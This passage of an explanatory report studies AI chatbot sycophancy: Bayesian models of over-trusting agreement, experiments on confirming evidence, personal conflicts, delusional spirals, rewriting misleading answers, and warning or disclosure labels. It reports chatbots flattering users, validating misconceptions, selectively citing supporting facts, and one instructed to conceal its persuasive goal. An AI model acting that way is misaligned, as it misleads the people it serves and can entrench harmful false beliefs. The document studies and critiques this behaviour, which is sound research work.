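How much a user should learn from agreement depends on how often the system agrees with people who are wrong. Suppose the user is 60% sure that signing the lease is a good decision. The user thinks the system agrees with 90% of good decisions and 30% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the user's confidence to:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

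If the system really agrees with 90% of good decisions and 80% of bad ones, its agreement warrants much less:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

The user calculates correctly from a wrong assumption about the system. If many users were in this position, the system would agree with 86% of them. Each of those users would be 82% sure of being right, but only 63% of them would be. The same figures apply to silence if "agrees" means "raises no objection".

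Asking again makes the error worse. A user who gets three agreeing replies and treats them as independent becomes about 98% sure. At the true rates, three independent agreeing replies would justify only 68% confidence, and if the second and third repeat the first, confidence should stay at 63%.

How often a chatbot agrees when it shouldn't can also change without the user noticing. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. A chatbot that stores details about a user may therefore agree with them more readily, and the user may take that agreement as a sign that it knows their situation well.

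### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

Chatbots also support users' views with examples and facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this can mislead a user who reasons perfectly from a wrong assumption about the source:

1. The user sees some initial data, d₀, and tells the chatbot a hypothesis, h*.
2. An impartial chatbot would draw new data from the real process, and with enough data the user would come to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth.
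3. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws data that h* predicts, so d₁ comes from p(d | h*).
4. The user treats d₁ as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, so that p(h | d₀, d₁) is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

If users voice each hypothesis as often as the initial data warrant, the average belief across users stays exactly the same after they see the new data, because those data were generated from their own guesses. But an individual who keeps receiving data drawn from the same hypothesis grows more and more confident in it.

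Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot then gave them another sequence that fit the actual rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which does not.

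| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise them but none about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. This suggests that the choice of sequences did more harm than the praise.

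Deliberately confirming guesses did not reliably reduce discovery compared with contradicting them (p = .143), so random examples may have helped partly because they were varied. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the comparison of confidence is less exact. The task was also a number puzzle, which has lower stakes than a lease.

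*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of up to 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.

Suppose a chatbot can report one of two true facts, and each independently has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth about the user's question. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so a user with the false opinion hears support for it 40% of the time. A chatbot that picks a fact favouring the user's opinion whenever it can will support the false opinion unless both facts point to the truth, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

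A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds in favour of the opinion by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 after each supporting fact. The correct factor, which takes into account that the chatbot selects supporting facts, is (1 − 0.4²)/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.3. The user therefore gives each supporting fact too much weight, in addition to hearing too many facts from one side.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false opinion. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened about half the time when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot.

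Simulated users were less likely to spiral into false certainty when the chatbot was restricted to true facts or when they knew it might be sycophantic, but neither condition eliminated the problem. The simulations show that even users who reason carefully can spiral this way, but they do not measure how often this happens to real users.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Three experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how agreement affects users. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in a conflict taken from Reddit, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives.

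Afterwards they used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings differed between people who received agreement and people who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
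| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which they already knew well. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

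These differences do not isolate the effect of agreement. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so its criticism may have caused part of the difference. The experiments had no neutral condition, and Cheng and colleagues note that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its effect, although they trusted it less than the same reply from a person. In the reference game, by contrast, people drew fewer inferences from ChatGPT's messages than from an adult's. One possible reason is that participants in the game had to work out what the speaker could have said instead, whereas these replies openly endorsed or criticised the user's behaviour.

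In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. This would fit with their inferring that the adviser had judged the conflict independently. But the researchers did not vary objectivity, and participants may have called the adviser objective because they liked its verdict. After the live chats, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of written comments, about as often as the critical one (8%).

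The sycophantic chatbot also rarely considered the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical chatbot did. A participant might infer from this omission that the other person had no good reason to be upset.

### Premises that nobody challenges

In the exchange about the lease, the user asks what to negotiate, so the claim about the rent is background information, which linguists would call "not at issue". If the user had asked "Is the rent low?", the chatbot could hardly have replied without giving a view. To challenge a background claim, however, the chatbot has to depart from the question. If it does not, it accommodates the claim, just as a reader may accommodate a claim that an answer takes for granted.

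Some benchmarks, such as ELEPHANT, measure how often models accept a user's assumptions without questioning them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes ELEPHANT. The annotators in the German studies of false presuppositions made a similar judgement about political prompts. These results describe how models behave and do not show that users conclude anything from an unchallenged premise.

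There are still good reasons to expect some users to treat the chatbot's silence about the rent claim as evidence that it is true. They may do so if they think the chatbot noticed the claim, could tell whether it was true, and would have corrected it if it was wrong. Confident, specific advice on negotiating a lease suggests that the chatbot knows something about rents, and many people expect an adviser to mention a serious mistake. The finding that people often took neutral replies as approval supports this, although those replies were about people's behaviour rather than a factual premise.

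Silence about a claim is weaker evidence of agreement when the claim is only background to the question. If a user mentions that their rent is low while asking how to negotiate, the person answering may not have considered whether it is low. Someone who has just discussed that point and raises no objection probably agrees. Users may overlook this difference, especially if they assume that a chatbot checks everything they write.

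Other users may infer nothing from the chatbot's silence. A user who has never doubted that the rent is low has no reason to wonder why the chatbot did not question it. This user still signs the lease on a false belief, which the chatbot failed to correct but did not strengthen.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask users how sure they are about the rent before and after reading a reply. Some would read advice that builds on the low rent, and others would read the same advice with a note that the system hasn't checked local rents. If confidence rose only in the first group, users would be treating the lack of a challenge as evidence.

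A user's premise may also become more persuasive when the chatbot repeats it. If the chatbot's next reply begins "With the rent that low", the user may later remember the low rent as something the chatbot found out, because people often forget where a claim came from.

### Learners and delusional conversations

Beginners are especially likely to start from a false premise. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used one chatbot that validated their misconceptions and another that corrected them. A separate language model identified the misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so even the validating one had the information it needed to correct them.

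Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and performed significantly worse with the validating chatbot than with the correcting one. The researchers judged that students relied too much on unhelpful replies in 47.4% of interactions with the validating chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one. The sample was small, but every student used both chatbots, so differences between students are unlikely to explain the result.

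False beliefs can have far worse consequences than a faulty program. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that these conversations had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages using the researchers' 28 categories. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Its labels agreed moderately with the researchers' own (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), only slightly less than the researchers agreed with one another (0.61).

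One user asked a chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted versions of that message into new conversations. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a kind of framework for consciousness. It presented the user's own premise, that the text could have such an effect, as a discovery.

The logs do not establish that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers included only people who reported harm and whose conversations showed delusional thinking, and they had no comparison group. Chatbots may be almost as sycophantic in ordinary conversations, and people with delusions may also prompt more agreement. The logs do show that the pattern in the simulations, a chatbot repeatedly affirming a user's false belief, occurs in real cases of harm.

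### Whether users notice

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on this questionnaire than less sycophantic ones. The difference was largest for uncritical agreement and smallest for excitement.

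In the programming experiment, however, 71% of the students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. They also rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. These students were concentrating on a task, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. The researchers had designed the chatbots to behave alike except when a student held a misconception. Students had to know that their statement was wrong to see that "You're right" was sycophantic, so those who needed correction could not recognize the sycophancy.

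Reddit discussions suggest how some users get around this problem. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users became suspicious of stock phrases such as "Perfect" and "Excellent". Others deliberately proposed bad ideas, compared the reply with other sources, or noticed that the chatbot changed its position when they reworded a question. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample is weak evidence of how many users ever become suspicious.

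All these methods except noticing stock phrases require the user to do something extra. A user can see praise in the text but can't see what the text omits. Without "Great thinking!", the reply about the lease would have looked less sycophantic, but the user could still have concluded that the rent was low and the lease sensible. In the first conflict experiment, a warm tone likewise made no detectable difference to how right people felt.

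Users who suspect sycophancy may carry on as before. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people trusted a chatbot less once they noticed its sycophancy, while others considered the behaviour acceptable or even desirable. They also describe two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

Users' approval ratings don't reliably reveal sycophancy. In the conflict experiments, participants rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the system again. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to be objective, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and in the other, 198 people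 received feedback on emails they had written.

Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because it was already agreeable. On one benchmark, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the most sycophantic version.

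The four versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their policy opinions, and sycophancy had no clear association with opinion change in the voice study. But people were more likely to become less confident after talking to the objective version than after talking to the ordinary one. Agreement may therefore affect people's confidence more than their opinions, as it did in the number puzzle.

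The preference for agreement is weaker in the data that companies and researchers collect to train and compare models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human choices between replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the other by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the set, and ties were the most common result in all three. The margin was often largest when the user's claim was valid, so some of this preference was for correct agreement.

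### When validation is useful

Some people want a supportive chatbot and benefit from it. In the Reddit discussions, users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation said they sought affirmation for emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. But other users feared that isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on praise, and one with health anxiety said the chatbot readily supplied illness statistics, which made the anxiety worse.

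Bhattacharjee and colleagues also hold that a chatbot should affirm valid claims, respect genuine preferences and acknowledge experiences where this is warranted. For example, a chatbot that says "It makes sense that you're nervous about a five-year lease" acknowledges the user's feeling without advising them whether to sign.

A reader may take support for a feeling as support for an action. A user who has spent months looking for premises and reads "It's natural to want to sign" could easily conclude that signing is fine. A reply can also validate users by disagreeing with them. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you", which may be exactly what the user hoped to hear.

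## Rewriting an answer so that its unstated claims are true

When a copy test shows that readers infer a false claim from an answer, the writer can state the missing fact, explicitly deny the false claim, remove the words that suggest it, or warn the reader to be careful. The writer may be a person who edits a company's prepared answers or a chatbot instructed to revise its own draft.

### Choosing a repair

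Stating the missing fact replaces a false belief with a true one. "Your plan leaves out the rent" contradicts the unstated claim that the café plan has no serious flaw, and it shows the user what to fix. But the writer has to know the fact, and a user who sees one flaw may conclude that there are no others.

Cancelling an inference takes less knowledge. A system that has not looked for flaws can still write, "This doesn't mean that your plan has no flaws." But the user doesn't learn of any particular flaw, and may forget the denial sooner than the praise. Students in the house experiment similarly forgot which items the speaker had said were absent. Cancelling also works badly against a presupposition, such as the one in "When you hand in your notice".

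Removing the wording that triggers an unstated claim gives the reader nothing extra to remember. For example, replacing "when" with "if" adds no words. This works only if particular words convey the claim, and no single word in the café answer conveys that the plan has no serious flaw. The writer could cut the praise, but that would withhold true information, and some readers would still assume the plan has no serious flaw because the answer doesn't mention one.

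A company can put a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" on every answer without knowing what the answer says. But a warning that appears on both sound and misleading answers can't help a reader tell them apart. A user who reads it may trust chatbots a little less and still not think about the rent.

Too many hedges can make an answer hard to find. If the café answer began by saying that every business is different, that results vary, that this is not financial advice and that the user should consult an accountant, a hurried reader could miss the one sentence about the rent, even though every caveat may be true. Hedges are more useful when they vary with the model's confidence. In the experiment by Steyvers and his colleagues, people were better at judging answers when the wording matched that confidence.

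### Rewriting the café answer

The original answer read, "Your plan has a clear concept and a busy location. Some new cafés make a profit in their first year. When you hand in your notice, ask about unused leave." Suppose the user pasted the plan into the conversation, so the system has read it but can't check what it says about the location. The system also has information showing that the plan leaves out the rent and that most cafés of this type lose money for two years.

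1. Replace "when" with "if". "If you hand in your notice, ask about unused leave" gives the same advice without treating the resignation as settled.
2. Put the missing risk beside the praise: "Your plan has a clear concept and a busy location, but it leaves out the rent." A reader is less likely to take in the praise alone if both are in the same sentence. "Leaves out" may also be safer than "does not include", because people can forget a "not".
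3. Say what the system did not assess. Changing "a busy location" to "by your description, a busy location" shows that the system is repeating the user's claim. A disclaimer at the end would leave the reader to work out which statements it covered.
4. State how most cafés do. "Most cafés of this type lose money for two years" does not depend on the user noticing the word "some".
5. Answer the question. The user asked whether to quit and will look for a verdict even if the answer doesn't state one. "Don't quit yet" would be a short reply, but "yet" suggests that the user should quit later. "Don't quit on the strength of this plan" avoids that suggestion.

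The first rewrite then reads:

"I'd advise against quitting based on this plan. It has a clear concept and, by your description, a busy location, but it leaves out the rent. Most cafés of this type lose money for two years. If you hand in your notice, you could ask about unused leave."

### Testing the rewrite

The writer has to test the rewrite on readers even though every sentence in it is accurate, because the original was accurate too and still conveyed false claims. The new test should also check whether readers infer false claims that the original did not convey, such as that the plan isn't worth pursuing. The system has no evidence for that claim, because a plan without a rent figure may still describe a good café.

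The table shows invented results. The immediate and delayed figures come from separate groups of 200 readers. The general warning is "AI can make mistakes", and the cancellation is "This doesn't mean that your plan has no flaws."

| Version | "The plan has no serious flaw", immediately | The same claim, a week later | "The plan isn't worth pursuing", immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 42% | 3% |
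| Original with a general warning | 43% | 41% | 4% |
| Original with a cancellation | 24% | 36% | 9% |
| First rewrite | 5% | 8% | 31% |
| Second rewrite | 6% | 9% | 11% |

The warning reduces the share of people who choose the false claim by three percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 13-point reduction to a seven-point increase, so it may have had no effect. The cancellation reduces the share by 22 points at first (13 to 31), but the 24% who still choose the claim are twice the 12% who chose it after the neutral control. A week later, the difference from the original answer is only six points and its interval includes zero, so a writer who ran only the immediate test would overrate the cancellation.

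The first rewrite almost eliminates the implication that the plan has no serious flaw, but 31% of readers now think the answer said the plan wasn't worth pursuing. Their inference is reasonable, because the answer advises against quitting, names a flaw and adds discouraging news about similar cafés. A cooperative adviser who thought the plan could be saved would probably have said so.

The second rewrite therefore adds a next step:

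"I wouldn't quit based on this plan. It has a clear concept and, by your description, a busy location, but it leaves out the rent. Most cafés of this type lose money for two years. The plan could still work, so I'd add the rent and check whether your savings would cover two years of losses. If you hand in your notice, you could ask about unused leave."

In the invented results, this reduces the rate of the new false claim from 31% to 11% without bringing back the old one. It also lengthens the answer from the original 30 words to 66. Adding more sentences to block ever rarer misreadings would eventually make the answer hard to find, so it makes sense to stop once the remaining errors are uncommon or unlikely to affect what users do.

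Readers may take the absence of agreement as disagreement in real conversations too. When Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy statements with different versions of a chatbot, those who used the objective version moved 0.36 points further towards disagreement on the rating scale than those who used the ordinary version (95% interval 0.16 to 0.56). But the objective version may simply have given them good counterarguments. Users also gave that version lower ratings, so a company that measures success by ratings might reject a more accurate rewrite.

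### Disclosing what a chatbot is and what it is for

Nobody can edit and test every chatbot answer in this way, but adding a label takes much less work. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI system.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a label protects people from persuasion. They asked 1,500 UK adults to each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot's instructions, the most persuasive ones from the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, told it to rely on facts and evidence and to hide its goal. All participants learned that a campaign promoting the policy had contacted them.

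One group saw no label. Another saw a card stating that the chatbot was an AI, followed by a banner that stayed on screen during the conversation. For the third group, the card also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card quoted part of those instructions, including the order to conceal the goal. Participants had to stay on the card's page for at least ten seconds.

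| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The chatbot is an AI, with its goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those shown no label also remembered seeing one.

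Disclosing the goal roughly halved the shift. Participants who saw the disclosure mentally argued against the chatbot more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not reliably angrier.

One unstated claim this disclosure may have corrected is that the chatbot's facts were a fair sample. In the earlier example of the café unit, three favourable facts raised the probability that the unit is good from 0.5 to 0.89 for a trusting user. For a user who thinks there is a probability *s* that the adviser reports only favourable facts, the result is:

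P(good) = (0.8³(1 − *s*) + *s*) / (0.8³(1 − *s*) + 0.4³(1 − *s*) + 2*s*)

At *s* = 0.22, the probability is about 0.70, so even mild suspicion halves the increase. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions had reason to be much more suspicious, yet they still moved 6.3 points. They may not have discounted the arguments as much as the instructions warranted, or some of the arguments may have been good regardless of how the chatbot chose them.

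The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because the goal, the method and the concealment always appeared together. The researchers also chose policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade, and they note that the effect might fade as people get used to such notices. An operator could also misstate the goal. There may be nothing to disclose for the café answer, since it can mislead the user even if nobody told the system to promote anything.

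### Warning users about sycophancy

A warning about sycophancy does not depend on a hidden goal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three warning banners with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. As in the earlier conflict experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable.

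The basic banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. The sycophancy banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third banner added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and people who saw no banner.

| Banner | Perceived objectivity of the chatbot | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
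|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Sycophancy and its harms | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two sycophancy warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective and trust it less. Neither warning reliably changed how strongly people felt they were right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

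The evidence for a gap between what people think of the chatbot and how much it influences them is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and belief in being right by a similar 0.08 or 0.09, though only the first reduction was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the 95% intervals for belief in being right include reductions of that size, extending to 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair, the results do rule out a benefit of 0.15 or more from the third banner.

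All the groups used the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence the warnings removed. The warnings helped very little, if at all.

The researchers suggest that general warnings may not feel personally relevant. People may accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it is flattering them. The researchers also suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that the warnings did not reduce. The banner also leaves the hardest part to users, who have to decide whether they are wrong this time. Even the perfectly rational users simulated by Chandra and colleagues did not always manage this.

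The notice in the political experiment was more specific and named the position the chatbot would defend, so participants could discount each argument as they read it. This may be why it worked better, but people may also find it easier to resist an argument about tax policy than praise for their own behaviour, and participants had to spend ten seconds on the political notice. "Sponsored" labels on individual books were specific too, yet most of the chatbot's influence on shoppers remained.

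Researchers could separate these explanations by testing different warnings on the same café answer. One group would read "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong", and another "This answer does not mention any problems with your plan, and the system has not looked for them." If specificity matters, the second warning should reduce belief in the false claim more.

### Asking users to recall an answer before rereading it

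A chatbot could also prompt users to recheck an answer before acting on it. In *Can we learn from errors?*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022) tested how best to correct people who remember an implication as a statement. Their first experiment used sentences like "The baby stayed awake all night", which people often misremember as "The baby cried all night".

All 120 students studied 30 such sentences. Then 60 of them tried to fill in the missing words from memory, and the other 60 read completed sentences, half of which had the implied words in place of the original ones. In each group, half of the students saw each original sentence again right after recalling or reading it, and the other half did sums. All the students later took a memory test.

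In the second experiment, 120 people took part online in two groups, and both groups received the same sentences. One group judged whether each sentence matched what they had studied, and the other only read another participant's judgements. The table shows how often people gave the implied words in the final test.

| What people did before the final test | Saw the original sentence again | Did not see it again |
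|---|---|---|
| Recalled the words | 14% | 67% |
| Read a completed sentence | 33% | 63% |
| Judged whether a sentence matched | 22% | 64% |
| Read someone else's judgement | 40% | 65% |

Seeing the original sentence again helped every group, and it helped most when people had first committed to an answer. In the first experiment, students who had recalled the implied words and then saw the original gave the correct words in the final test 95% of the time. Recalling the sentence without seeing the original again did not reduce errors.

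A chatbot should do more to help users check its answer than advise them to reread it. It could ask, "What did this answer tell you about problems with your plan?" and then show the relevant passage next to the user's reply. Asking the question without showing the passage would probably not help.

The benefit may be smaller for chatbot users. The final test followed within minutes, so the experiments do not show how long the corrections last. They also used isolated sentences with a clear original to compare against. If a user remembers the café answer as calling the plan sound, the original answer has no sentence that would correct them, but the rewritten answer includes the words "it leaves out the rent".

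### Showing users what the system assumed

These repairs all begin after the system has produced a misleading answer. Another approach looks for the assumptions about the user that may have led to that answer. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models what a user probably wanted. In one version, a model lists its three most likely descriptions of the user. In another, it scores nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wants validation, wants information or is right.

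For prompts about personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. A model that treats the café user as someone who wants encouragement could easily list two strengths and no weaknesses.

To test whether these assumptions influence replies, the researchers trained a simple statistical model, called a linear probe, to predict each score from a language model's internal activity. The probe yields a direction, **v**, along which the predicted score rises. While the model writes, the researchers can then change its internal state, **h**, to:

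**h** + α**v**

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Weakening the assumptions that users wanted validation or emotional support made the models less likely to validate users. Strengthening the assumption that users wanted information or practical help made the models only slightly less likely to accept flawed premises. The method also had little effect on answers to questions that presupposed something false about cancer. This may be because changing an assumption about the user can't supply information the model lacks, whether that is medical knowledge or a missing rent figure.

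The steering results suggest that these internal directions affect sycophancy. They do not prove that a model's stated assumption causes its reply, since a direction could also capture language features that tend to occur with that assumption.

Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect different things from an AI than from a person. When people imagined sending an AI a message worded to seek reassurance indirectly, they expected mainly validation or emotional support in 58% of cases. When a second group judged what someone sending such a message to another person wanted, the figure was 94%. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which could explain part of the gap, but people also expected more information from an AI in a further comparison with more closely matched wording.

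The researchers suggest showing users the assumptions and letting users change them. For example, the chatbot might display "I've assumed that you have decided to resign and want encouragement" above the café answer. A user who hadn't decided could correct this before reading further.

It is unclear whether users would correct a wrong assumption if they saw it, and some might ignore it. Displaying an assumption could even increase trust in a bad answer by making it seem carefully tailored to the user. The order of steps also matters, because asking models to score their assumptions before replying sometimes made the replies more sycophantic.

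Researchers could measure these effects with a copy test, showing users the café answer with and without the line about assumptions. They would count how many users corrected the assumption and ask the rest whether the answer had said the plan was sound.
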